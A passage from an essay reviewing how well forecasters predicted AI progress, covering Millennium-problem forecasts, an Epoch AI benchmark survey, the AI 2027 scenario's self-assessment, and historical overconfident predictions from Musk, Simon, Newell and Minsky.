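- Olympiad problems take gifted students an afternoon and need only known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a mathematician's whole career.
- Solving one would take new concepts, and language models can only apply existing ones. Some forecasters thought this would require an entirely new kind of system.
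- Reinforcement learning needs problems whose solutions a developer can score, which may be hard to create beyond the level of human experts.
- Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.
- The Clay institute's two-year wait after publication made the early deadlines almost impossible to meet.

The argument from olympiads proved mistaken, though it looked sensible at the time. In an interview with Epoch AI, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt judged that the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as a middling or easy olympiad problem. This was a fair description of existing systems but a bad guide to what their successors would do a year later. Todd made a similar mistake when he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

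The argument about new concepts is harder to score. OpenAI's agents finished an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already developed, so forecasters with low estimates may have been right that models couldn't yet supply a major new concept, even if they misjudged what the Navier–Stokes problem required. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman says the creative core of mathematics is conceptual discovery and understanding, not proving theorems. If he is right, a forecast about Millennium problems doesn't test the most important part of mathematical depth.

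Forecasters who relied on the prize rules will probably score very well. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because the Clay institute would have needed a published solution by the end of 2025. Nobody had published one by then, so his Brier score for that deadline will almost certainly be 0.0004. Even Todd's 7% would score well under those rules. A forecaster can thus be right about the wording of a question and badly wrong about what machines can do, so a table of scores can mislead readers who haven't seen the questions.

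Mayland gave much higher chances for later dates, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind, working with mathematicians, might solve a Millennium problem within about a year and a half. Many others who gave high chances also cited this statement, while those who gave low chances generally ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Hassabis was wrong about which company would claim a solution first, but his date was off by only a couple of months. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

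Forecasts on Metaculus had been moving later. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median forecast moved from December 2033 in January 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026, three months before OpenAI's claim. But only 17 people had answered, and their forecasts can't be scored until a journal publishes a proof. On another Metaculus question, by isinlor (2020), forecasters in November 2025 gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem.

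### People who expected fast progress

Forecasters who already expected fast progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers, made predictions for the end of 2025. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measure | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Result |
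|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, with human experts at 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
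| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Some of these forecasts were easier than they look because OpenAI's o3 had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 72%. Still, the median forecast was close on most benchmarks and too high on one. The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half and greatly overestimated public concern.

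Forecasting benchmark scores accurately doesn't show that someone is also right to expect HLMI by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls that inference naive. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as well as, and very slightly better than, those who expected it sooner. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect a long wait for HLMI if she thinks the benchmarks leave out most of what matters. Epoch AI gives Ege Erdil as an example. Accurate benchmark forecasts therefore can't settle his disagreement with Kokotajlo and Lifland.

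The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In February 2026 it concluded that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as the scenario predicted, and moved its likely dates for AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer. A later assessment, which Todd cites, put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. An event that the scenario placed in October 2027, 30 months after its publication, would happen in January 2029 at two-thirds of the pace, or between January and November 2028 at 70–90%.

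Those errors are small for a scenario that many readers thought absurd, and its revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The group had also presented the scenario as the most likely course of events, not as its median forecast. When delays can be much longer than any speed-up, the median date falls later than the most likely one, so some slippage was to be expected.

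The *AI 2027* team graded its own scenario, and mostly graded the events leading up to AI taking over AI research. The scenario's boldest claims are about what happens after that, and nobody can score them yet. The team also moved its central forecast later and then, after METR's November study, earlier again, all within a year.

### Dates that came too early

Elon Musk has predicted several times when AI would surpass people, and the dates that have passed were too early. In July 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote that it would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. At the end of 2025, models still couldn't do many jobs that ordinary employees do. In January 2026 he said AI would surpass people by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest.

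Musk may eventually be right, but that would earn him little credit, because someone who keeps predicting an event for next year will be right whenever it happens. His record also shows why Todd's rule about company leaders is hard to extend. Todd tested it on claims about the near future, so it would be a mistake to triple a leader's timeline for AGI and treat the result as a forecast.

AI researchers have made overconfident forecasts since the field began. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics considered beautiful. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1970, a magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare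 and tell a joke, was three to eight years away. He later said he had been misquoted.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Nicholas Carlini (2025) uses the Minsky quotation to argue for wide margins of error. Carlini, a computer security researcher who was about to join Anthropic, wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if, within three to five years, language models outperformed human experts at most economically useful thinking, or if they had only become cheaper and somewhat better. He expected something in between, but thought it a mistake to rule out either.

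His case for the high end starts from his own errors. Until about 2021 he thought language models were toys and was fairly sure that predicting the next word could never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. Models then passed every limit he had set. Physical law stops a hot-air balloon from reaching the Moon, but no such law stops language models from improving. He therefore asks sceptics to name in advance the achievement that would change their minds.

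His example for the low end is the American space programme. NASA, created in 1958, put a person in space within three years and landed people on the Moon by the end of the 1960s. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, though an intelligent observer might have expected a Moon base soon after the first landings. NASA's share of the federal budget rose about 40-fold in seven years, then fell by half within five years and never recovered. Spending on AI has also grown at a rate that can't last, though AI companies, unlike NASA, have customers who pay for the results.

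Carlini saw a possible plateau in the newly released GPT-4.5, which seemed only slightly better than GPT-4. The next 20 months provided strong evidence against a plateau. His margins still look reasonable, because his forecast period ends between 2028 and 2030, but their width is a drawback. Under the range formula, a very wide range avoids large penalties but is always marked down for its width, and it gives people little help in deciding what to do.

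### Whether to move every date earlier

Most of the people in these reviews underestimated progress, which is a reason to move some forecasts earlier. Researchers who expected to wait until 2054 for a result that OpenAI claimed in 2026 probably expected related abilities too late as well. But forecasters who have already moved their dates in response to the results of 2025 and 2026 have no reason to move them again because of the same results.

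The number of misses also overstates the evidence, because many of them reflect the same error about the pace of progress. Todd's main error was to doubt that the faster trend since 2024 would continue, and anyone who shared that doubt would have forecast too low on nearly every benchmark. Large surprises are a reason to widen a forecast's range as well as move it, since a forecaster who was wrong in one direction may be wrong in the other when conditions change.

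For literature and philosophy, the larger difficulty is that nearly all the forecasts people can score concern benchmarks, revenue or mathematics, because scoring requires a result that everyone accepts. Reinforcement learning requires the same thing, so the scored forecasts come mostly from the areas where training works best. They would show people underestimating AI even if the novels that models write had not gained any depth.

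Whether a forecaster should change the date by which she expects models to write great novels depends on why she chose it. If she chose a late date because she thought AI in general would improve slowly, the record gives her good reason to move it earlier. But a 94% score on FrontierMath is barely relevant if she chose it because she thinks models lack taste or because nobody can score a novel easily.

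A forecast of when models will match the full range of human thought depends on the last field they match. Suppose someone expected models to match the best mathematicians in 15 years and the best novelists in 20. If models match the mathematicians in only three years, her forecast for matching both is still 20 years, unless whatever sped up progress in mathematics also speeds up progress in fiction. In the past, success in one field has been a poor guide to success in the next. For example, a computer beat the world chess champion 29 years before a language model was claimed to have solved a Millennium problem.

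A few forecasts cover literature, such as the AI Impacts date for a machine-written bestseller, but none has reached its date yet. FRI asked its panel which of three scenarios panelists would say in 2030 best matched the world. Experts gave an average of 23% to the fastest, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. But in that scenario AI also develops cures for cancer and outperforms every software engineer, so the figure doesn't show what they thought about novels alone. The Marcus–Brundage bet treats Pulitzer-calibre books as a separate task, and its panel should reach a verdict in 2028, which may be the first result that can be used to score a forecast about literary depth.
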